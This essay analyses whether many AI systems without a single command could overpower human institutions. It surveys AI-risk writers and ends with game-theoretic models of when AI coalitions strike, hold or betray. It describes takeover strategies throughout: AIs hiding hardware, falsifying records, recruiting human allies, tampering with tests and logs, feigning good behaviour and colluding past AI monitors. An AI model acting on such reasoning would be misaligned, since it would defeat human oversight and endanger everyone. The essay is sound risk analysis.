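# Could many AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage without a unified command?

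## What a decisive advantage is, and what it means to have no single command

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and later writing on AI risk has mostly imagined that the advantage would belong to one AI system, or to the one company or state that controls it. But many AI systems, from different developers and with different goals, might together overpower the governments, armies and companies through which people now run their affairs, without any one system in charge. Whether they could depends partly on the AI systems themselves and partly on how coalitions work, which historians and political scientists have studied for much longer.

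An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with some software around it, that takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from the ones its developers or users meant to give it. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system but could be dangerous in a capable one. Money, computing power, access and influence help with nearly any goal, so a misaligned agent may try to acquire them against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Writers on the subject call this power-seeking.

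Unlike human conspirators, AI agents can also be copied. Everything a model has learned is stored in a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run a second instance as easily as the first. Kaj Sotala writes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that if someone found an efficient method for general intelligence when computing power was already plentiful, that hardware could suddenly run thousands or millions of AIs.

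### Why the usual account has one winner

Bostrom's reasoning starts from the gap between the leading AI project and the next one. As Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to his book, a project gains a decisive advantage if its capability exceeds its rivals' by enough. The gap grows with the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom's term for the climb from human-level to far superhuman ability. In past technology races the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead, so a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably end before the runner-up's began.

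A slower takeoff can end the same way if it speeds up as it goes. In Bostrom's example, two projects start six months apart. Each needs nine months to reach the point where the system contributes most of its own improvement, followed by three months of very rapid growth. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower enters its rapid phase.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce a contest of this kind to an inequality. Let AT be the time the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence, and LT the lag between their starts. The leader ends up alone if

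AT < LT + DT.

With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, all in the same unit, they put the probability of a single survivor at close to 1. They call that outcome unipolar, and one with several surviving superintelligences multipolar. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so in this model the speed of takeoff, on which Bostrom relies heavily, makes no difference by itself. They also assume that the AIs cannot settle a conflict by bargaining, so the model does not cover an alliance between leader and follower against someone else.

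Bostrom thought the winner might well use its lead to form a singleton, which he had defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able among other things to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He expected an AI to be more likely than a human group to take that step, partly because human conspirators have to worry about each other. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives a version of this argument in which a movement with 60% support can disenfranchise the other 40%, but then nothing obvious stops a faction inside the 60% from turning on the rest. A single coherent AI has no factions, but a group of separate AIs attempting a joint takeover might have many.

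Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the idea of a single winner in a dissent he contributed to the same reading guide. He pointed out that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Katja Grace adds that all the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and the AI could still lack a decisive advantage, because the instances work for different parties and do not form "a strategic unit". A joint takeover would need some way to bring their combined capability under one direction.

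### A lower bar, and a takeoff by many

World domination is a demanding standard. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) proposed a lower one, the major strategic advantage, which means having technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The lower standard matters because an AI could wreck civilisation and perish with it without ever dominating the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may need to be safe from every existing or future attack.

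The lower threshold matters for groups because several AIs could meet it without any of them winning. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes a world in which many developers have built unaligned prototypes of modest ability. Each prototype calculates that its chances are poor but that a more capable rival will make them worse, so it acts early. The prototypes form no alliance, and society eventually contains them all, after catastrophic damage.

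Collective takeoff, described in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), is a different route that could lead to a decisive advantage. Sotala builds the idea from the arguments of two earlier writers. Magnus Vinding argued that a lone human is hardly more capable than a lone chimpanzee, and that human power comes from millions of people who accumulate knowledge and cooperate. An AI with the abilities of one person would therefore do best by trading with human society. J. Storrs Hall argued on economic grounds that even a self-improving AI should specialise in what it does best and buy the rest, because the whole economy is improving too.

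Hall suggested that digital minds running a thousand times faster than human ones would increasingly deal with each other, because waiting for a human to do an hour's work would feel to them like waiting a month and a half. In Hall's scenario, the AIs' economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, and at some point the community can do without humans, although none of its members could have done so alone. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast from data. Sotala also notes that the speed advantage covers only mental work, so an AI that needs something manufactured may still have to order it from people.

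### Three distinctions

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith introduced the term "global vulnerability condition" for a situation in which humans keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it, active safeguards stop them, or both. He treated a single AI with a decisive advantage as the extreme case. He sorts these conditions by the kind of power-seeking that would be enough to disempower humans.

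Power-seeking is easy if an attempt is very likely to succeed, as it would be for a system with a dozen open routes past every safeguard. An AI facing an easy takeover can more or less ignore the consequences of failure. Power-seeking is non-easy if success is a real possibility but failure is too. Carlsmith compares this to robbing the local drugstore, where a person might get away with it but has to weigh the chance that they won't.

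Power-seeking is unilateral if one system can succeed by acting alone, for instance a model that breaks out of its developer's network and takes control from there. It is multilateral if several systems have to act. For example, the AIs running a country's power grid, banks and military logistics might be able to seize the country together, even if none of them could do it alone.

Multilateral power-seeking can be coordinated or uncoordinated. It is coordinated when, for example, an AI assigned to monitor another AI recognises a grab for power and approves it anyway. The two may have exchanged messages, or each may have anticipated what the other would do. In Carlsmith's hypothetical example of the uncoordinated kind, company A's best model goes rogue, people turn to company B's model for help, and then B's model goes rogue too. Neither model helps the other or expects help.

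Carlsmith stresses that a threat from many AIs takes more explaining than a threat from one. All the relevant systems have to be misaligned. If they coordinate, the explanation must cover how they are able to, why they are willing to split the gains, and why they prefer each other to a deal with humans. If they do not coordinate, they must all go rogue so close together that people cannot catch and correct one before the next begins. He also describes a borderline case in which other AIs see a rebellion start and join it for a share of the spoils, with no contact beforehand.

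### One AI or ten thousand?

All of this assumes some way of counting AIs. Suppose ten thousand instances of one model seize control of a country. If we count them as one AI, the takeover was unilateral and there is no coalition to explain, whereas counting them as ten thousand AIs makes it an enormous conspiracy whose members somehow stayed loyal to one another.

Carlsmith has used two rules for deciding what counts as one AI. He used to treat instances as a single agent if they shared a causal history and worked towards the same outcome in the world, specified without reference to any particular instance. This included retrained successors with unchanged goals but excluded systems from different laboratories that happened to share a goal. He now leans towards a simpler rule, which counts each copy of a set of weights as a separate AI. He admits that this has odd results. A single exchange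 with a chatbot may draw on several copies, but it feels wrong to call that a conversation with several AIs. And if one copy escaped, duplicated itself and took over with its duplicates, he would still be inclined to call the takeover unilateral.

The label matters less than two facts about the instances. The first is whether they have the same goals. Copies usually would, but an AI might want power for its own particular instance, which would make its copies rivals, like the clones of a thoroughly selfish person.

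The other question is whether the AIs go wrong together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with human values. With a single superintelligence, humanity has one chance of getting an aligned AI. With a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be aligned, which they tentatively judge safer. This assumes that each AI's chance is independent, but ten thousand copies of one model are much closer to a single chance. Carlsmith expects some correlation to persist even between generations of models, and between companies that use similar training methods.

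A copy is one running instance of a given set of weights. A lineage is a group of models that share weights or training ancestry and so tend to behave alike. This is looser than Carlsmith's older sense of the word, which requires shared goals. The number of copies gives the number of actors, but the number of lineages is a better guide to how independently they will behave.

### A scale of command

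"Without a unified command" could describe anything from a quarrelsome alliance to a set of strangers. Four degrees are worth separating.

| Degree of command | What keeps the members in line | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | The orders of a single decision-maker | One AI directing its own copies |
| Binding agreement | An agreed procedure, with penalties for breaking it | States running a joint AI project under an enforceable treaty |
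| Loose coalition | A common opponent, for as long as the alliance pays | AIs from several developers covering for one another |
| Parallel action without contact | Nothing | Models at two companies going rogue separately |

A unified command is one decision-maker, or one agreed procedure, whose orders all members of a group carry out. A binding agreement therefore counts as unified command even when the parties dislike each other. For example, Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that an international treaty setting up a "CERN for AI", with strong punishments for any country that broke it, would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is similarly broad, and would include a world democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement.

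A joint takeover without unified command has to fall in the lower half of the table. In a loose coalition, the members act together against a third party but keep their own goals and the ability to leave. Any member can defect by leaving or by betraying the others, for example by informing their opponent. In parallel action, there is no joint arrangement to defect from. Real groups will not always fit into one row. AIs that anticipate each other without communicating fall somewhere between a coalition and parallel action. Thousands of copies with identical goals might behave as if they were under unified command, although nobody gave orders. A coalition can also move up the table if one member takes control of the others along the way.

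### Four tests

The evidence on joint takeover ranges from sixteenth-century conquests to experiments with software agents, and it is easy to infer too much from a striking case. Readers can compare the cases by asking four questions about each.

1. Did the group prevail over the strongest institutions that opposed it?
2. Did the result last?
3. How much coordination did the group need?
4. Who held the gains afterwards?

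How much strength the first question requires depends on time and place. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Beating weak or marginal opponents is little evidence of a decisive advantage, and a group that did great damage without gaining control has shown at most a major advantage.

A decisive advantage differs from a temporary lead in how long it lasts. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review recounts that it could in theory have used this monopoly to establish a world government. It did not, and the monopoly ended. Pimpale uses a narrower working definition that includes durability. The holder must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

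The question is what coordination the group needed, which may differ from what it had. Some groups with a commander would have won without one. Some coalitions held together only because the enemy was already collapsing, so they are weak evidence of how a coalition would fare against a well-organized opponent.

Most members of a winning coalition can still end up with nothing if one member takes all the gains once the common enemy is gone. The conquistadors' local allies in Mexico and Peru are the obvious case to examine. With AI, some humans might also end up with part of the gains, either because they sided with the AI systems or because the systems were acting for them all along.

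## The argument that many AIs could overpower human institutions, and the objections

Most versions of the case for a joint takeover rest on four premises.

1. AI systems come to do much of the world's work, including running its infrastructure and fighting its wars.
2. Many of these systems are misaligned, and would seek power if they had a good chance of getting it.
3. Humans depend on some AI systems to catch and stop bad behaviour by others.
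4. The systems that do the checking fail at the same time as the systems they check.

If all four premises hold, AI systems could take control from human institutions without anyone in command. Even people who are optimistic about AI often expect it to do most work and to supervise other AI. But they disagree with pessimists about how many systems will be misaligned, whether the failures will coincide, and whether the AIs would gain anything from a takeover.

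### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, drew on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing power needed to train a human-level AI and to run it afterwards.

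The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that each trained copy would then use 10^14 FLOP per second. Once training was over, the same computers could supply

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with the US armed forces, which are less than a hundredth of the size even with reserves, and with the world's working-age population, of which it would be 5 to 10 per cent. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it, which might take their number into the billions.

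The number of copies depends on the ratio of the compute needed to train the AI to the compute needed to run it. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, which alone increases the number of copies tenfold. He noted, however, that using all of her central assumptions would have given an even higher number. He had chosen figures that fit an early arrival of such AI, around 2036. At the 2021 price of roughly a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, the training run would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output and far more than anyone could afford at the time.

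Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave newer figures in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he says this matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. A million such instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei also assumes much more capable AI than Karnofsky does, since he defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

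The two estimates are therefore within a factor of about thirty of each other, although Amodei expects the copies much sooner. Neither estimate is a measurement. Amodei repeats his definition from an earlier essay, and his well-known country of 50 million geniuses is a thought experiment. He is also imprecise about speed, describing the AIs as running hundreds of times faster than humans and, in the same passage, as taking ten actions for each of ours. He adds that the physical world or slow software may limit them.

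### From numbers to power

A large population of AIs is dangerous in this way only if its members act together against humans, and Karnofsky acknowledged that he was assuming this. He asked readers to suppose that humans "for some weird reason" kept building AIs that coordinated to overthrow them. He also considered the objection that AIs controlled by many different parties would balance each other, and replied that a balance would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. That is true, but the objection is mostly about whether they would be willing to coordinate.

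Karnofsky later gave this difficulty more weight, guessing in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in coordination between AIs at different companies. He still thought humans would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were attempting a takeover, even for different reasons. He also argued that running many copies could help safety research, since a few months with roughly human-level AI could yield millions of person-years of work on making the next systems safe.

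Critics of the 2022 scenario have asked what hundreds of millions of new workers would do. A trading firm that suddenly acquired a million employees would have to write job descriptions, create layers of management and stop people from getting in each other's way. A million patrol drones would be easier to put to work than a million analysts. New drugs and machines also have to pass through trials, factories and regulators, and faster thinking shortens only part of this process. AI managers might solve some of these problems, and research may divide up more easily than other office work. But the delay matters if rivals build comparable systems within a year or two, because the first developer's AIs would then have lost their head start.

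The AIs would also need computers to run on. Humans could shut down or bomb the data centres of AIs that rebelled openly, so Karnofsky supposed the AIs would first acquire property safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later. They might falsify a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. From such a base they could build weapons and robots until they were ready to fight.

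This part of the scenario leaves out most of what rival governments would do. States that saw human-level AI as a military technology would probably pay for much of its development and use the first copies to work on weapons, surveillance and better AI. Their rivalry might keep any one group of AIs in check, but it might also lead the states to build fortified data centres with their own power supplies, much like the sites Karnofsky's AIs would be looking for. Far fewer than 300 million copies could be just as dangerous in the right places, so the exact number matters less to the argument.

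### Checks that fail together

The argument for simultaneous failure comes mainly from Paul Christiano. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) described a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. People in that world understand less and less of what goes on around them. They train AI systems by looking at results because they can no longer judge individual decisions, and they leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems because events move too fast for humans.

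Christiano does not think it is bad in itself for AI systems to become able to disempower humanity by acting together. They gain that ability even in the futures he is optimistic about, where people are safe because they waited until they had good reason to trust those systems.

Christiano's worry about trust comes from training AI systems on results. A system that earns a high score when its code passes a test could write good code, but it could also tamper with the test, or alter the logs so that a later inspection finds nothing wrong. A developer who catches the tampering will give it a low score, which may teach the system to stop cheating, or to cheat only where nobody will notice. Christiano said he did not know which was more likely.

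If one of many AI systems misbehaves, the others can stop or report it, so even a misaligned AI has good reason to behave while takeover is impossible. But takeover may become possible for many systems at about the same time. Each system then does well by joining if the others join, but badly if it joins and they do not. Christiano compared this to a revolt or a coup. There is one stable situation in which humans are in control and no AI risks attempting a takeover, and another in which humans have lost control and the AIs no longer deter each other.

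Several things could move the world from the first situation to the second. A war would make strange behaviour harder to notice and to stop. A few systems might act early, and as events became more chaotic, others might conclude that humans were losing and join in. Systems might also signal to each other that it was time to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems would need to act early for others to join.

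Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of per cent. He thought people would probably have been fine if all the deep-learning systems of early 2023 had turned on humanity at once. If the danger was real, he expected clear experimental evidence of it to appear before the danger arrived.

Everyday behaviour may be a poor guide, though. Karnofsky's 2025 interview includes the suggestion that an AI's best strategy could be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Small failures would give some warning, for example if an AI wanted only to control its own computer for thirty seconds. But Christiano feared that developers would train such failures away and so teach AIs that only a very large attempt was worth making.

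### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the opposing case in 2021, when he reviewed a report on AI risk that Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner described human society as a collection of badly aligned agents, such as China and Amazon, that competition keeps under control. He expected competition to control AI systems too, because any dangerous system would appear in a world already full of other capable ones, including specialised systems for cyber defence.

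He found it especially hard to believe that American and Chinese military AIs would work together. Their developers would build them to fight each other and would have strong reasons to make sure they did. For all these systems to deceive humans together, they would have to go wrong in the same way from the start and stay loyal to one another for years, despite many opportunities to defect. If an AI did begin to take over, governments could use force against its hardware. Aschenbrenner suggested that the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and that missiles could destroy data centres.

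In his written replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith distinguished between AIs all being misaligned, all being deceptive, and actively collaborating. He thought shared misalignment was very plausible, because if nobody has worked out how to align advanced agents, everyone who builds them is building misaligned ones. He expected a good deal of deception to follow, but no grand plan among all AIs from the beginning. He thought collaboration was possible but that the danger did not depend on it.

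He was also less confident about the missiles. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so a model could be a threat without controlling much of the world's hardware. It might buy or steal access to hardware, or operate under the protection of a company or government that did not believe there was a problem.

Amodei, like Carlsmith, thinks that similar training methods may produce shared faults, and he notes that most systems may descend from a handful of base models. Even if most AIs behave well, he adds, a small misaligned minority could do great harm if attack turns out to be easier than defence. The summary of Karnofsky's interview gives two more hopeful arguments: the side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won, and several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

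Shared faults make the checks less reliable, but they do not by themselves make rival systems cooperate. A misaligned American system might still benefit from exposing a misaligned Chinese one. Aschenbrenner seems right that a worldwide conspiracy lasting years is implausible, but his argument is weaker if humans can lose control without one.

### The click-maximisers

Carlsmith's answer to Aschenbrenner includes a toy case of this kind, a world dominated by very powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. The AIs are about equally strong, so they compete, and none can defeat the rest. But humans and the institutions that serve them can no longer compete with any of the AIs. Carlsmith expects that humans would end up without power and that the world's resources would go towards generating clicks.

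The AIs in this example have no alliance or common goal, and they hold each other in check as Aschenbrenner predicted, but humans lose anyway. Carlsmith compares the humans to chimpanzees. No single human rules the world, and human groups restrain one another, but this has not given chimpanzees any say in what happens to them.

Competition among AIs therefore protects humans only if humans are still serious competitors. Carlsmith saw two ways they could be. People might learn to build aligned AIs that are as capable as the misaligned ones. Or they might have other advantages, such as control of computing hardware, existing armies, or useful work from AIs they do not fully trust. He thought these other advantages would be temporary at best if AI kept improving. Aschenbrenner put much more faith in them, and much of the disagreement between the two is about how long the advantages would last.

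The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that a balance of power among competing AIs would last. Software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so a small difference in ability could grow until one system dominated the others. They add that even a lasting balance would turn out badly for humans. Both claims rest on reasoning about how software scales, not on observed cases.

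The example assumes its most important step, that humans have already fallen behind. But it does show that humans can be powerless in a world with many rival AIs and no coalition. By the tests set out earlier, the AIs have prevailed without coordinating, and they share the gains among themselves.

### What a takeover story still has to explain

Carlsmith wants a story of coordinated takeover to explain, among other things, how the AIs would be able to coordinate. Karnofsky remarked in a footnote that AIs could simply open email accounts and write to each other. But they would have to do this under surveillance, and each would need some confidence that the others were not reporting everything to their developers. Carlsmith notes that people can make coordination harder by monitoring communications between AIs and by giving different systems different incentives.

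Whether an AI would benefit from a takeover is harder to say. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, treats takeover as a choice that an AI compares with its best peaceful alternative. The comparison depends on how content the AI is with that alternative, how much it values the outcome of a successful takeover, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes failing, and whether it objects to anything it would have to do. If one AI can take over very easily, most of these considerations no longer matter. It has many paths to choose from, so it can avoid whatever it objects to, and even a slight preference for more power could be enough to motivate a takeover.

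All of the considerations apply again if the AI needs partners. Partners with different values will want part of the winnings, so each AI can expect to gain less from success and must again consider that it might fail. According to the essay, writers on AI risk have paid much less attention to such cases, and this is a weak point in the classic arguments.

Humans could also offer AIs deals. An AI that wants more computing power might get it by exposing a conspiracy, or might join some humans in a scheme that leaves those humans with a real share of control. In his exchange with Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith said that he expected complicated bargaining between humans and misaligned AIs, rather than a single bloc of AIs, while the AIs were not yet overwhelmingly powerful. He found this somewhat reassuring, but he listed AIs informing on each other among the measures that might buy time without solving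 the problem.

These questions about partners don't apply to an uncoordinated takeover, but it is unclear why so many AIs would independently go rogue within a short period. Such failures a few years apart would look like a series of accidents, and people could learn from each one.

Christiano's account offers a partial answer. Rebellion might start to look worthwhile to AIs of similar ability at about the same time, and a war or an earlier rebellion could set off the rest. The failures would not really be independent, since each AI would be reacting to what the others do. This scenario falls between a coalition and parallel action, and it seems the most plausible version of the argument. The AIs could act without a treaty or a long-kept secret if they drew similar conclusions from the same events, which is more likely if they come from a few lineages.

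### Would AIs gain from fighting?

Another objection is that even if AIs could win a war against humans, they probably wouldn't want to fight one. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and whoever starts one may lose it. Economists who study war therefore usually expect rational opponents to settle, as long as both are open to compromise. An AI that wants resources could earn them through trade, under laws that also protect it from other AIs. And if humans are so weak that AIs could defeat them easily, they also pose little threat, so AIs have less to gain from defeating them. On this view, AIs would keep using the legal system they inherited, and humans could keep their property and rights under it long after AIs had become more capable than humans.

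A coalition also has to expect resistance. Wealth, company revenue and national power are very unequally distributed, but a single holder rarely has more than 80 per cent of any of them. If power among AIs follows a similar pattern, a group that tried to seize everything would face other AIs with a stake in the existing order. People should also have some warning, because AIs will probably get better at acting together gradually. People would discover minor collusion before anything on a world scale, and governments could respond to it.

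There are several replies. The damage from a war might be trivial compared with what an AI with very long-term ambitions could gain. If it hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system, fifty years of rebuilding on Earth would be a minor setback. Even weak humans could be dangerous to AIs, because they could build new AIs with different goals. Law also protects property only while those with the means of violence respect it, so if AIs run the armies, humans will depend on their restraint.

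The most serious reply is that a misaligned AI with an advantage over humans may expect to lose it soon, either because researchers learn to align its successors or because a newer model replaces it. It would then have to use the advantage or make a deal quickly, and a deal that transfers a lot of power within a few years is hard to trust. If AIs came to own 95 per cent of all capital but had no part in government, for example, they would know that a government could tax or confiscate their wealth. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

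People who make the objection also have an answer here: change the institutions. AIs with secure legal rights would have less reason to rebel and less of a common grievance to unite them. Carlsmith likewise lists making an AI's peaceful option more attractive as one way to keep it from going rogue. This might work, but it turns a prediction about AIs into a recommendation that humans would have to act on in time. The objection does show that AIs able to take over would not automatically try, but it is less reassuring about a period when power is shifting fast and nobody can make a believable promise.

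### Losing control when nobody takes it

In every case discussed so far, at least some AIs want power that people did not give them. Humans might also lose control without any AI or group of AIs trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025.

Growiec and Prettner describe an economic mechanism that could bring this about. A firm that lets AI make its decisions cuts its costs and gains customers. Its competitors might prefer to keep people in charge, but people decide more slowly, so firms that rely on them lose ground. The same pressure applies to armies, probably more strongly. Humans as a whole could lose control without anyone wanting that to happen, through many separate choices that may each have been sensible for the person who made them. Growiec and Prettner expect the change to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much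 faster than human ones.

Competition does not always have this effect. Aschenbrenner pointed out that in 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although a country that did might have had a vaccine at least six months earlier and gained a large advantage over others. He took this as a sign that societies are more cautious about new technology than arguments from competitive pressure suggest. Carlsmith replied that societies have been less cautious about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Regulators also had the legal power to block vaccines, and it is doubtful that many of the decisions firms now hand to AI are subject to a similar check.

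Growiec and Prettner use the term "AI takeover" for both gradual disempowerment and a deliberate seizure of power. The outcome for humans could be much the same, but "advantage" fits gradual disempowerment less well, because an advantage is something one party holds over another. In the purest form of gradual disempowerment, each AI does what its owner asks, and no AI is trying to prevail over anyone. The immediate gains may go to shareholders and officials, even if they too understand less and less of what they own and govern.

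One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if people tried to take their decisions back. If the AIs would resist and win, they have a decisive strategic advantage, even if they acquired it one contract at a time and have never used it. The click-maximisers are probably in this group, since any of them would lose clicks by giving way. If the AIs would comply, and people fail to act only because they cannot agree or cannot accept the losses, then humans have lost control without any AI having gained an advantage over them. The two cases could look identical for years, because an AI that was waiting for a good time to resist would also do everything its owner asked.

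## Models of when a coalition holds and when it breaks

Game theorists and political scientists have built simple models of alliances, revolts and wars, and several apply to groups of AIs. These models make it easier to see which assumptions lead to a lasting coalition and which lead to an early betrayal. They contain no data about AI, and most of the numbers below are illustrations rather than estimates.

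### Strike now or wait

Suppose an AI wants the whole world for a single purpose, such as making paperclips, and every other AI wants it for a different purpose. To succeed, the AI has to beat humanity and then beat the other AIs. If all the AIs have the same chance in that final war, then

chance of final success = chance of beating humanity ÷ effective number of AIs.

The number of AIs is "effective" because some rivals matter more than others. A newcomer far behind the older AIs counts as less than one AI, and a newcomer with a much better design counts as more than one.

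Suppose the first AI starts with a 1% chance of beating humanity, and this chance doubles every year. The effective number of AIs starts at one and grows 1.5 times a year. After six years the first AI has a 64% chance against humanity, but there are 11.4 contenders, so its chance of final success is about 5.6%, up from 1% at the start. Soon afterwards, waiting begins to lower its chance of final success, because its chance of beating humanity cannot rise above 100% and new rivals keep arriving. By year ten its chance of final success is down to 1.7%.

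If the two growth rates are swapped, after six years the AI has an 11.4% chance against humanity but faces 64 contenders, which reduces its overall chance to about 0.2%. Its chance is highest at the start, at 1%, so its best choice is to strike at once, although it will almost certainly fail. Striking at once would still be best if it started at 10% or 0.001%, because only the growth rates affect this choice. The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early, much like the weak prototypes in Sotala's scenario. People would probably see a series of failed attempts before a serious one.

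In the model, quick plans also do better than reliable ones. With the first set of growth rates, a plan with a 50% chance of beating humanity in year three gives a 15% chance of final success, while a plan certain to beat humanity in year seven gives only 6%.

An AI might also try to change the growth rates by sabotaging new AI projects, or by staging a limited disaster to frighten people out of building more AIs. It could also pool its knowledge with other AIs. If the group's strength then grew faster than the number of outsiders, none of its members would need to act quickly. This would be the worst case for humans, because a patient group would probably make fewer mistakes than a single AI in a hurry.

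All of this assumes that only one AI can win. An AI that wants red paperclips and an AI that wants blue ones could agree to make 70% of one and 30% of the other, and each new rival would then be much less of a threat. The model also assumes that new contenders keep appearing. If building a powerful AI takes an enormous facility that few can afford, the number of rivals will hardly grow and patience will be the better strategy.

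Groups of AIs could come under the same pressure. Several factions might each hope to dominate eventually but prefer to grow stronger first. Some valuable targets, such as data centres, are lightly defended. The first faction to seize them would gain an advantage over the others, but it would also start a war with humans, perhaps before it was strong enough to win. Each faction may then strike early because it fears that another will. A faction with human allies might move even sooner, since their help could make a quick victory possible.

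Humans might well defeat the first faction that tried to seize targets such as data centres. But the attempt could prompt the others to act before the remaining targets were gone. This rush depends on the targets being easy to seize and hard to take back, so better-guarded data centres would give every faction less reason to hurry.

### Two allies who could betray each other

A coalition can also break from within. Suppose two AIs are allied against humanity, and either could attack the other without warning. The table shows each AI's percentage chance of ending up with everything, with the first AI's chance on the left.

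| | Second AI waits | Second AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI waits** | 50 : 50 | 10 : 51 |
| **First AI attacks** | 51 : 10 | 20 : 20 |

If both wait, they are sure to defeat humanity and then have even chances against each other. But the first AI does better by attacking, whatever the second does. It gets 51 instead of 50 if the second waits, and 20 instead of 10 if the second attacks. The second AI is in the same position, so both attack and get 20 each instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody else is in the contest, the other 60 points when both attack are humanity's chance of surviving.

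People often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas because they expect to meet again. If the two AIs played this game many times, and each responded to a betrayal by attacking in every later round, a traitor would gain one point once and lose 30 points in each round after that. Even a 4% chance of another round would make waiting the better choice.

This doesn't work if the first betrayal destroys the victim. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and the prospect of meeting again doesn't help because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. The percentages in the table are chances of winning everything, so the two AIs are in the gunslingers' position. Repetition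 could still help them earlier on, while they exchange small favours such as covering up each other's mistakes. But an AI that expects its partner to betray it in the end has less reason to be loyal in the meantime.

The alliance would be more likely to hold if someone could penalize any AI that attacked. A two-point penalty would make waiting the better choice for an AI that trusted its partner, and an eleven-point penalty would make it the better choice even for an AI that expected an attack. But it is unclear who would impose the penalty, since humans are the alliance's target and a third AI powerful enough to punish the other two might prefer to eliminate them both.

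The result also depends on a very small advantage, 51 points instead of 50. If a surprise attack gave the attacker only 49, each AI would want to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. The game would then resemble the revolt Christiano described, in which each AI does well by joining only if the others join. Fearon thinks two states in this situation could easily solve their problem by talking. Two AIs might find that harder if humans were monitoring their messages, but they would have no reason to lie to each other. Whether a coalition of AIs is fragile therefore depends heavily on how much an attacker gains from surprise, and nobody knows this for AIs.

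### Rebel alone, join others or stay within the law

The two allies had no peaceful alternative to compare with their alliance. An AI with a legitimate place in the economy would have one. Suppose it has these options:

- It can rebel alone, with a 5% chance of gaining everything.
- It can join a coalition of ten equal partners, itself included, which has a 60% chance of winning and will split the gains evenly.
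- It can accept a lawful share of 5% of the world's resources, which it is certain to receive.

If a rebellion fails, the AI gets nothing. The best option depends on how much the AI values additional resources. If value is linear in resources, the AI needs twice the resources to be twice as well off, but if value grows with their square root, it needs four times as many.

| Option | Linear value | Square-root value |
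|---|---|---|
| Rebel alone | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × √1 = 0.05 |
| Join the coalition | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.60 × √0.10 = 0.19 |
| Take the lawful share | 0.05 | √0.05 = 0.22 |

An AI with linear value joins the coalition, while an AI with square-root value takes the lawful share. The second AI would join only if the coalition had at least a 71% chance of winning.

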